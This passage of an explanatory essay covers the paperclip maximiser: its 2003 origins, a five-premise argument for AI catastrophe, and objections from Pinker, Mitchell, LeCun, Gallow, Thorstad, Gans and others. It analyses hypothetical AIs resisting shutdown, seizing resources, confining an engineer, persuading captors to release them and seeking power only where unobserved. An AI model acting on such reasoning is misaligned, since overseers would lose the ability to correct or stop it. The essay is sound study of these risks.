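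Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument applies to people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss that has no contact with reality, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be worthless. Utilitarians who want the most happiness and those who want the least suffering agree about most everyday choices, but at the extreme one group wants a universe full of bliss and the other an empty one. Taken far enough, the argument would condemn everyone's values except one's own, and perhaps even one's own if a persuasive book changed them. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than a universe of paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless one. If he is right, small differences in values are not always ruinous. If he is wrong, giving any single optimiser unlimited power is a mistake,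 even if it is human, and perfecting its values is the wrong way to seek safety.

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Richard Loosemore instead criticises the machine's design. He proposes checking code that makes an AI consult its programmers whenever its plans seem to differ from what they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), which Loosemore quotes at length. Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI would not have to consult them about the rewiring first.

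It would, if the machine must consult before every action. Yudkowsky's warning is about a different rule, which treats approval as one more quantity to increase. The warning holds for that rule, for the same reason as in the Regret Button example. Loosemore called the change from one rule to the other trivial. It may be easy to write, but the machine still has to recognise what counts as an action and as honest consultation, even in situations nobody tested.

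### Knowing what people mean

Much of this dispute took place before any machine had a good grasp of ordinary concepts. Today's language models can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, and why blowing up a building is the wrong way to get a woman out of it.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the burning-building essay, objecting to readers who took it to predict that machines would never understand human values. He wrote that he had meant that what a machine must *want* is complicated. The essay supports this reading, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing. *Magical Categories* is harder to defend in this way, because it describes the real problem as communicating boundaries that no training data could fully mark out. Human writing has turned out to convey a great many of these boundaries. On this point, Hibbard's confidence in a learnable human consensus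 looks better now than in 2006, at least for cases where people agree.

That kind of knowledge doesn't determine what a machine will do. The hotel cleaner knows that guests want clean baths but leaves them unscrubbed because the pay depends on the number of rooms. Hibbard's original machine could likewise predict that everyone would hate the molecular faces and make them anyway, because its reward came from the recogniser, not from its understanding of people.

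Engineers might try to make the machine's own understanding of human wishes its objective. Arbital's definition allows this, since it rules out only simple "non-meta" goals, and "do what people would want" is a goal about goals. But if one model scores how well another has served people, the score is a proxy that hard optimisation can make unreliable, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Training on people's approval has a related weakness, because people sometimes approve of flattery.

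Yudkowsky allowed one short wish, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", but only to a genie that already shared the wisher's values. A language model can now explain much of what that wish means. Its explanations are much better evidence that it understands the wish than that it would act on it when something else earned a higher score.

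## The paperclip maximiser: origin and argument

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. With enough power, it would turn the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips. Paperclips are a convenient example because almost nobody cares how many there are, unlike human happiness, which Hibbard chose as his machine's objective. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips carry none of the emotional weight of curing cancer or winning a war.

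The two texts that introduced the paperclip example in 2003 mention neither a factory owner nor an instruction to an AI to make paperclips, although both are part of the story as many people know it.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest known mention of the paperclip maximiser is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. He wrote that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that devoting intelligence to this goal seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their full moral architecture. He did not explain the example or present it as new.

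Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper he presented at a conference in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August 2003. The paper was on his website by 5 August. It cites Yudkowsky on two other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips. Bostrom must have finished the paper before the conference, so he may have thought of the example before March. The two men knew each other's work, and either could have taken the idea from the other in conversation, or each could have invented it alone.

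Yudkowsky said in 2018 that, as far as he knew, he was first. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he remembered as more detailed than the one from March 2003. Apparently nobody has claimed the money.

A later search of the archives with an AI model found nothing earlier than March 2003. But it also wrongly dated the first mention of paperclips on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky founded, to June 2004. In the SL4 archive, Yudkowsky discusses a "paperclip optimization process" with another member, Keith Henson, on 15 February 2004. The search therefore missed at least one message, and it may also have missed one from before March 2003.

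Successive versions of the paperclip maximiser entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, have credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between him and Yudkowsky, and finally to Yudkowsky's message. In the surviving record, Yudkowsky mentioned the idea publicly more than four months before Bostrom, but this doesn't show who thought of it first. The earliest surviving explanation of the idea is in Bostrom's paper.

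### Bostrom's two uses of the example

Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first mentions paperclips when arguing that such a machine need not have human motives. It could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Here he is arguing that such a mind is possible, not describing an accident.

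The accident comes three sections later, in a discussion of risks. Bostrom imagines that "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. The machine's top goal ends up being to make paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't explain what the programmers wanted or how their mistake led to paperclips. They might have asked for paperclips and forgotten to set a limit, or asked for something else entirely.

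Between these two passages, Bostrom explains why a machine with a clearly defined top goal would keep it. If a machine with goal X considers rewriting itself to pursue Y, it judges the change by its present goal. Pursuing Y would probably produce less X, so the machine keeps X as its goal. Bostrom meant this as reassurance that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, and as a reason to build superintelligence with one explicit top goal. The same reasoning would lead a paperclip maximiser to protect its goal from programmers who want to correct it.

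Bostrom still concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because he thought it could reduce other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

### The argument in five premises

Neither text from 2003 sets out the whole argument step by step. Later work filled in the steps, mainly Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a 2012 paper by Bostrom and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Put together, the premises are:

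1. **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including paperclips.
2. **Maximisation.** Someone builds, on purpose or by accident, a very capable AI that tries to increase one quantity without limit and gives no weight to anything else.
3. **Instrumental convergence.** Such an AI has reason to gather resources, improve itself, and stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
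4. **Decisive advantage.** The AI becomes so powerful that nobody can stop it.
5. **Harm without malice.** People occupy space, use energy and contain atoms that could go into paperclips, so the AI destroys them without hating them.

If all five premises are true, the AI kills everyone. Orthogonality is only the claim that such a machine is possible, while maximisation and decisive advantage are predictions about what will happen. Much of the uncertainty about the conclusion therefore comes from those two predictions.

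#### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible AIs can vary freely, with some caveats. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which includes choosing good means but not worthwhile ends.

Yudkowsky defended a strong version in a podcast conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which his institute, MIRI, published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018). He asked listeners to imagine a visitor from another dimension who gives humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip people make. People would find very effective ways to make paperclips. They would also keep growing food and doing research, because hunger and ignorance would reduce the number they could make. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could plan the same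 way without being paid, because paperclips were its goal.

On his account, the AI needs to work out only how many paperclips a policy will produce and which policy will produce a very large number. These are questions of fact, so the AI needs no view about what is good.

Henson had questioned this in 2004, suggesting that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, which do a better job, and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky replied, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" People want paperclips to hold papers together, but that purpose is not part of the machine's goal.

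The thesis requires only that some possible minds keep their goals as they become more intelligent. Yudkowsky told Harris that humans may not be such minds, because making people smarter can change their values. In a December 2004 message, he partly blamed his parents and other adults for his old belief that superintelligences would be benevolent. They told him so often that intelligence has nothing to do with morality that he spent his effort arguing the opposite.

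#### Maximisation

Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives an exact definition. The machine's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts:

$$U=\sum_i t_i$$

Here *t* is the lifetime of paperclip *i* in seconds, and the sum covers every paperclip that ever exists. One paperclip that lasts a thousand years counts as much as a thousand that last a year each, so the machine can increase the sum by protecting old paperclips as well as by making new ones. It only has to choose, from the plans it has examined, the one it expects to yield the highest sum, even if a better plan exists.

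The formula is a plain sum, so the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. People rarely value things this way, and a machine that does is willing to take enormous risks. Suppose, ignoring how long the paperclips last, that it can make a trillion of them by cooperating with its owners. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, enough for 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips of one gram each. If a failed attempt to seize the planet leaves the machine with none, the attempt is the better bet whenever its chance of success exceeds about one in six quadrillion. The machine would probably wait for better odds, but it would not need to be confident of success.

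This premise does not follow from orthogonality, because a mind that maximises one quantity can be possible without anyone building one. Programming or training would have to produce a machine with a single stable goal that has no upper limit and no competing values. Bostrom's advice to give superintelligence one explicit top goal would have made such a machine more likely, at least if the programmers chose the goal badly.

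#### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro's paper opens with a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers take precautions, will resist being switched off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. More computers and more time would help it win at chess, as they would help with almost any other goal, so Omohundro did not need to assume that it wanted power. Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, and his list of common means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Yudkowsky had made much the same point about "convergent" subgoals in 2001.

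A simple example shows how these means support one another. A machine makes 100 paperclips an hour. It can stop for ten hours to build an identical machine, after which the two make 200 an hour. After *T* hours, it will have 100*T* paperclips if it never stops, or 200(*T* − 10) if it builds the second machine. Building yields more after 20 hours. Over 1,000 hours, it yields 198,000 paperclips rather than 100,000, so the machine chooses to build.

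Now suppose its owners decide to switch both machines off at hour 15, when the machines have made only 1,000 paperclips. Preventing the shutdown would result in another 197,000 paperclips, so the machine has a reason to prevent it even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on.

Even an errand can give a machine a reason to avoid being shut down. In his conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." Yudkowsky added that this assumes the machine's only instruction is to fetch the coffee.

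How alarming a paperclip maximiser's behaviour looks depends on its abilities. An older version of the Alignment Forum entry says that one of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them, much as a law-abiding hobbyist would. Instrumental convergence becomes dangerous when the machine understands that people could stop it, can plan far enough ahead to benefit from new resources, and gives no weight to the harm it does in getting them.

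#### Decisive advantage

An AI trying to take over the world can do little harm if someone can switch it off. In 2003 Bostrom thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could block any interference with its goal. Yudkowsky's institute had started from a similar assumption. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and human survival, quotes its early "default scenario", in which the first self-modifying AI beyond human level has, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

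Both accounts relied on an AI improving quickly. If an AI can improve its own design, and the improved version is better at making further improvements, it may surpass everyone before they can react. Bostrom thought the last stage might take days. He also thought that an AI confined to a computer and able to communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited a game in which Yudkowsky played the AI and talked people into letting him out. This is some evidence of how firmly people keep a promise in a game, but it is weak evidence that a real AI could persuade guards who have more at stake.

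An AI might become dangerous without first rewriting itself. Yudkowsky told Harris in 2018 that he had become less focused on self-improvement. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength at board games without understanding or redesigning itself. LessWrong describes a slower route, in which society hands more and more work to machines until an AI with one narrow but effective trick can take control of the rest. On either route, the AI has to overcome people and any other AIs whose goals differ from its own.

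#### Harm without malice

In 2016 Yudkowsky listed the parts of his case and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he rejected. The list, which Caplan (2016) reprinted, describes leaving someone alive as an "opportunity cost", the economist's term for what a person gives up by choosing one option over another. A paperclip maximiser doesn't hate anyone, but by leaving a person alive it would give up the paperclips it could make from their atoms.

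Turning people into paperclips would add very little to the total. All living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, enough for 400 trillion one-gram paperclips if any atoms will do. That is less than a ten-trillionth of what the whole Earth could supply. Somebody who valued human life even slightly would leave people alone and use the rest. But the machine's goal gives human life no weight, so it would still count the extra 400 trillion paperclips as an improvement.

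A paperclip maximiser would probably kill people mainly as a side effect of taking the planet apart, or earlier to stop them from switching it off or building a rival, rather than for their atoms. A shutdown or a rival could lose it far more paperclips than their bodies would supply.

*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that the AI would not leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids, because living things store a great deal of energy close at hand. Using that energy would let the AI think, build and launch probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. Burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, according to the essay's estimate, which its author says is an old recollection. The exact figure hardly matters, since any gain is enough for a machine that gives people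 and animals no weight.

### An order for a million paperclips

Asking for a limited number of paperclips may not stop the AI from making more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is to make at least a million. After making a million, it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because its sensors could be faulty or it could have miscounted. It keeps making paperclips because each one makes success slightly more likely. Bostrom called the general problem "infrastructure profusion", meaning that a machine turns more and more of the world into equipment for serving its goal. A summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) distinguishes this from "perverse instantiation", in which the machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers did not foresee.

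Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2016 with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to work in Disney's *Fantasia*. In *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Conn (2016) reports that Yudkowsky used the broom at a conference in New York to show what a badly designed AI might do. The broom has one goal, ignores everything Mickey does to stop it, and multiplies. In a talk that year, Yudkowsky gave the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. A maximiser may not stop once it has filled the cauldron, because it can always try to be more certain that the cauldron is full.

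The machine's expected score is simply the probability that it has succeeded. If that is 99.9%, an action that raises it to 99.99% adds 0.0009, and, like the Riemann machine, the broom would take even so small a gain at any cost to the workshop. Invented numbers for the paperclip order show how this continues:

| What the machine does | Chance that a million paperclips exist | Gain in score | Possible charge for effort |
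|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the order | 99.9% | | |
| Recounts, and makes a thousand spares | 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Builds a second factory in case of error | 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.01 |
| Seizes the world's steel and guards every paperclip | 99.9999% | 0.000009 | 1 |

With no penalty for effort, the machine takes every step in the table, because each one removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt and the gains shrink but never reach zero. With the penalties in the last column, it recounts the paperclips, makes the spares and stops, because the penalty for a second factory would far exceed the gain.

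The limit on the order still helps, because at most 0.001 remains to be gained, so a small weight on human life would protect people, as in the Riemann example. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has no such ceiling. Even if its designers made human survival worth a trillion paperclips, it would sacrifice human survival for the 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips it could make from the Earth.

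A penalty on effort also does not prevent harmful acts that take little effort. Suppose an engineer might switch the machine off before it finishes checking. Locking her in a storeroom raises the chance of success by 0.000009 and adds an effort penalty of only 0.000001, so the machine locks her in. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalise the harm as well as the effort, which would require them to describe the harm.

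Another remedy is a stopping rule, under which the machine accepts the first plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, carries it out and halts. It would then have no reason to seek more certainty. Economists call this satisficing, or settling for good enough. Bostrom pointed out that it allows a modest plan but doesn't require one. Seizing the world's steel would also meet that threshold, so the rule would accept that plan if the machine considered it first. An ordinary production run seems more likely to come up first, but this depends on how the machine searches. The designers would also have to apply the rule to any helpers the machine builds, or the machine might halt and leave them running.

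### Paperclips or squiggles

In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky complained that retelling had distorted his example. He said that AI researchers are "not dumb enough" to tell a powerful AI to make paperclips, and that the first general AI would come from a research laboratory, not a paperclip factory. He worried that people do not know how to give an AI a particular goal and make it keep that goal, so the AI might end up doing something that looks random to them. The paperclips stood for any result that is worthless even on a very generous view of what might have value.

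In his version, the builders try to give the AI a sensible goal, but it comes to pursue a different one. When it has enough power, it looks for the arrangement of matter that best satisfies that goal per gram. This is a tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip, and the AI fills the universe with copies. The curtain-opening hotel robot had the same kind of fault but much less power. The molecular smiling faces have a different origin, because in Hibbard's design people chose smiles as the sign of what they wanted.

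By April 2023, LessWrong's editors had renamed the entry "Squiggle Maximizer", after these meaningless shapes, which it calls squiggles. They added a note saying that many people had wrongly taken the example to be about outer alignment (the choice of goal), when the lesson was about inner alignment (whether the AI adopts that goal). The revision history on the Alignment Forum shows that the note first stated this as fact, and that a later edit attributed it to Yudkowsky, as something he "has since stated".

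That edit was right, because the early messages do not make clear what Yudkowsky meant. The one from March 2003 mentions neither molecules nor a failed attempt to give the AI another goal. In February 2004, he told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". This sounds more like a warning about choosing the wrong goal, though he was half joking. He may well have had the molecular version in mind, or have described it in the message he later tried to find. The terms "inner" and "outer" alignment came into use only around 2019, so the note describes his earlier intention in later language.

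The factory version appears in Bostrom's own *Superintelligence* as well as in popular retellings. The book describes an AI that manages production in a factory, is given the final goal of maximising paperclips, and converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom, one of the two people who introduced the example, had therefore adopted the version that the other, Yudkowsky, called a distortion.

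Some readers rejected the new name because they thought it merged two different ideas. They argued that the term "paperclip maximiser" need not keep its original meaning, and that the story of an AI that takes an order too far is still a good way to introduce the subject. One asked why tiny molecular shapes were more likely than ordinary paperclips or anything else. Others sympathised with Yudkowsky's complaint, and one blamed the confusion on writers who kept repeating the same example, when using several would have made the point clearer.

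The objectors are right that these are two ideas, and the difference affects what could prevent the disaster. If someone orders a factory AI to maximise paperclips, the objective is incomplete, and adding a limit, a penalty for effort or some weight for human life could repair it. These additions would not help against squiggles if training failed to make the AI adopt them.

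## How the paperclip maximiser was received: objections, replies and popular use

Most critics have attacked the factory version of the paperclip maximiser, in which an AI is told to make paperclips and takes the instruction to a harmful extreme. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made that version famous in 2014. Over the next few years a psychologist, several computer scientists and an economist argued in print that it would not happen, but they disagreed about which premise was false.

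### Whether intelligence brings good sense

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote one of the best-known dismissals of the paperclip maximiser in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he calls this and similar stories "self-refuting". He says they assume that people could be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI could rewire brains yet misunderstand a simple request. Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means. In another passage, reposted by ArtsJournal as *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a machine that pursues paperclips and ignores everything else "artificially stupid".

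The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that the machine might understand the trouble but have no reason to avoid it, because the damage is to things that people left out of its objective. He added that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

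Pinker partly concedes this earlier in the same extract, where he writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" to explain why a clever machine need not want to conquer anyone. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and it weakens his objection, because a machine that can be clever without wanting power can also be clever without caring about people. Weighing conflicting goals is a skill, but a machine with that skill can still weigh only the goals it has.

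His point about testing is stronger. Engineers develop machines in stages and would probably notice a factory AI that used its staff as raw material. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what could fail, and that the existing safety culture had not prevented Chernobyl or Fukushima. Testing also shows only how a machine behaves while it is weak enough to test.

Pinker and Russell disagreed even about which side Russell was on. Pinker had listed him among the experts who were not alarmed. Pinker (2019), in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, defended the listing by saying that Russell had given "reasons for optimism" and five ways to manage the risks. Pinker took these as signs that the fears had been misconceived from the start, whereas Russell thought the risks were manageable only if researchers changed how they build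 AI.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the idea that anyone could insert a goal into a general intelligence. Russell had imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of the human population. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied that a machine's goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through its life in human society, and that common sense and social judgment would temper them, though she admitted that she couldn't prove it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar view from biology. Evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish, so their intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and the paperclip scenario is "highly unrealistic" because it completely separates intelligence from values.

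Mitchell expected general AI to take many decades, if not centuries, which now looks far too long. She was closer on how it would acquire common sense, since language models learned a great deal of it from human writing. But even if intelligence comes with values, they may not be kind. A cuckoo chick, for example, has evolved to push its host's eggs out of the nest.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) criticises writers for defending orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and then treating hostile AI as likely. The criticism is fair, because showing that something is possible does not show that it is likely.

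### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, only better. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

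Müller and Cannon accept each premise under its own sense of "intelligence", but think the two cannot be combined. A general intelligence could examine and revise its goals, as people do, which makes orthogonality doubtful. A purely instrumental intelligence resembles today's Go programs, which play superbly but represent nothing beyond the board.

They imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

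The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answered in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that nothing stops the program from having every thought on the list. He separates being able to consider a claim from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent mind can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is true. If "better" means "wins more games", the program will correctly reject the claim that, other things being equal, sparing humanity is better.

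A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the change by its present goal, as Bostrom argued in 2003, and would nearly always keep that goal.

Häggström gives an exception, in which a maximiser would agree to change its goal. A stronger AI captures the maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser rewrites its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make 10¹⁷ paperclips, a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and look after them for ever. The maximiser agrees because this yields more paperclips than refusing.

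The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal of making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been just paperclips. This is correct, but it applies only if the machine has one clear final goal. Häggström doubts that people have one, and a trained machine might not either. He also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would discover objective moral truths, but it would still have to care about them for them to change its behaviour. Müller and Cannon mention that moral insight might not motivate a machine, but think anyone who relies on this point needs a further argument.

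*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) objects that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a machine could give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational. But a machine that picks actions by their expected number of future paperclips will protect that goal whether or not rationality requires it to.

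Müller and Cannon concede at the end that they may be wrong. They also accept that a badly designed, highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. The factory version describes a badly designed instrumental AI, so they concede much of what they set out to deny.

### The coffee robot

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that people seek to dominate one another because evolution gave them the drive, and that machines lack it because they never evolved. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the public argument that the article set off with Russell and others.

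Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off first is *p*. Leaving the person alone is then worth 1 − *p* and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses the button however small *p* is.

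Zador objected that killing people is dangerous because others will retaliate. If they would stop the robot with probability *q*, pressing the button is worth only 1 − *q*, so the robot should press it only when *q* is smaller than *p*. LeCun proposed adding safeguards to the objective. If harming someone carries a penalty *h*, pressing is worth 1 − *h*, so when *p* is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 protects the person.

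Both corrections work, but Russell complained that his critics had changed the problem and then disputed his conclusion. He claimed only that a dangerous subgoal can appear without anyone putting it in, and he was right. He and his critics actually disagreed about whether designers would think of all the safeguards they needed.

LeCun thought that leaving safeguards out of an AI's objective would be like building a car without brakes. He argued that engineers could add new terms to the objective when unforeseen problems appeared, and that a second AI designed only to neutralise a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He also noted that a robot told to fetch coffee has no reason to stay on once it has delivered it. Russell answered that companies were already giving powerful systems the wrong objective, and cited Facebook's maximising of clicks. By LeCun's own account, Facebook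 had stopped doing this several years before. The example supported both sides, since Facebook had chosen a bad objective but had been able to change it.

One of Zador's suggestions shows how hard it can be to list all the necessary safeguards. He said that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. The robot would avoid a penalty for harming people, but nobody could turn it off. Russell said this was one of the outcomes he wanted to prevent.

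LeCun's plan to correct bad behaviour as it appears has a further weakness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper on how trained systems could acquire dangerous goals, warns that negative feedback might teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching, if power still helps it earn rewards.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thought the disagreement might come down to tolerance for risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not.

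### How much power most goals call for

The coffee robot has one goal in one invented situation, but Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of both. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests that claim by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He gives every possible world a random score for how much Sia wants it, independent of the other worlds' scores, and then asks what she is likely to choose.

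Between any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. She might want to dismantle humanity for its atoms, or she might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of π. When there are three or more options, some become more likely than others. Under a further assumption, that the scores follow the same bell curve for every world, the expected score of an option *A* varies across possible Sias with a spread of

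$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{W}P_A(W)^2}$$

where σ is the spread of the score for a single world *W* and *P* is the probability that *A* leads to that world. An option certain to produce one particular world has a spread of σ. An option that leaves four worlds equally likely has half that, because good and bad scores partly cancel. Options with a wide spread come out top more often (and bottom more often), so Sia leans towards those that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three options, she chooses the most favoured about 38% of the time and the least favoured about 29%.

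He found two other leanings, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. He found none towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such, and concluded that the leanings "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

The weak spot is the random scoring, which treats a world with a trillion paperclips and a world with a trillion and one as no more alike than any other pair. Hardly any goal that people would write down or train for works like that. If more of something is always better, raw materials usually help, and the tendency to seek them is much stronger than any Gallow found. In a discussion of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, and asked critics which probabilities he should use instead. To answer, they have to say which goals an AI is likely to have, but instrumental convergence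 was attractive because it didn't require knowing that.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the much stronger claim that many AIs would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

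He then examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which many people have taken as mathematical support. In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down for good or stay on and settle into any of three other states. If someone ranks the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first a quarter of the time, so most rankings give the machine a reason to stay on.

Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. With 12 states in Dreamland and three outside, a random ranking of all 15 puts a Dreamland state first 80% of the time. So if the theorem shows that machines will resist shutdown, it also shows that engineers could get most of them to choose Dreamland. A sensible machine would presumably treat the different ways of counting sheep as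 much the same, in which case the number of available states is not a good guide to what it would do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that it isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A bank and a laboratory, for example, each make some things possible that the other doesn't.

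The prediction becomes firmer as an agent approaches absolute power. A choice that would let the agent bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other choice, whatever the agent wants, because its favourite outcome is among those available. On this view, instrumental convergence is of little use for predicting how the average office assistant will behave, but very useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine with a good chance of taking over the world.

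### An AI with its own control problem

The economist Joshua Gans analyses the paperclip maximiser using Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's "jungle" model, in which the strong take things from the weak, instead of the usual economic models, in which people trade because everyone gains. Even in the jungle, a paperclip maximiser must spend resources to become powerful. Gans assumes that it gains power by writing and switching on a new AI that specialises in doing so.

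A paperclip maximiser that built an AI stronger than itself couldn't be sure of controlling it, just as people can't be sure of controlling a superintelligence. Gans reasons that a superintelligent maximiser would understand this and decide not to build the stronger AI, which would also keep people safe from it.

Gans states his main assumption, which is that an AI can neither improve without creating a successor nor solve the control problem with perfect confidence. If it can do either, the paperclip apocalypse remains possible. An AI might improve without a successor by renting more computers, for instance, or by running exact copies of itself. Copies that want paperclips to exist, no matter who makes them, would have little reason to fight each other.

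The argument also works only if the AI is cautious. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips without a successor. A more powerful successor would make a hundred million if it kept the same goal, and none if it didn't. An AI that cares only about the expected number should build the successor whenever the chance of it keeping the goal is above 1%. People would hesitate at those odds, but the maximiser has no reason to. Gans's argument is therefore weakest for the machine he set out to study. He thought the greater danger was a person who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power.

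### What training produces

This matters only if a machine acquires a goal, and modern AI systems acquire theirs, if they have any, through training. One popular argument holds that a good outcome is unlikely because there are far more bad goals than good ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

They compared it with a counting argument about overfitting, which is when a neural network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Many rules can fit the same training examples, as eight classifications fitted the trainer's labels in the three-pixel example, and far more of those rules fail on new examples than succeed. If counting rules were a reliable guide, trained networks would almost never work on new data. They usually do, so training must strongly favour some rules over others, and the number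 of bad rules does not show that training will produce one.

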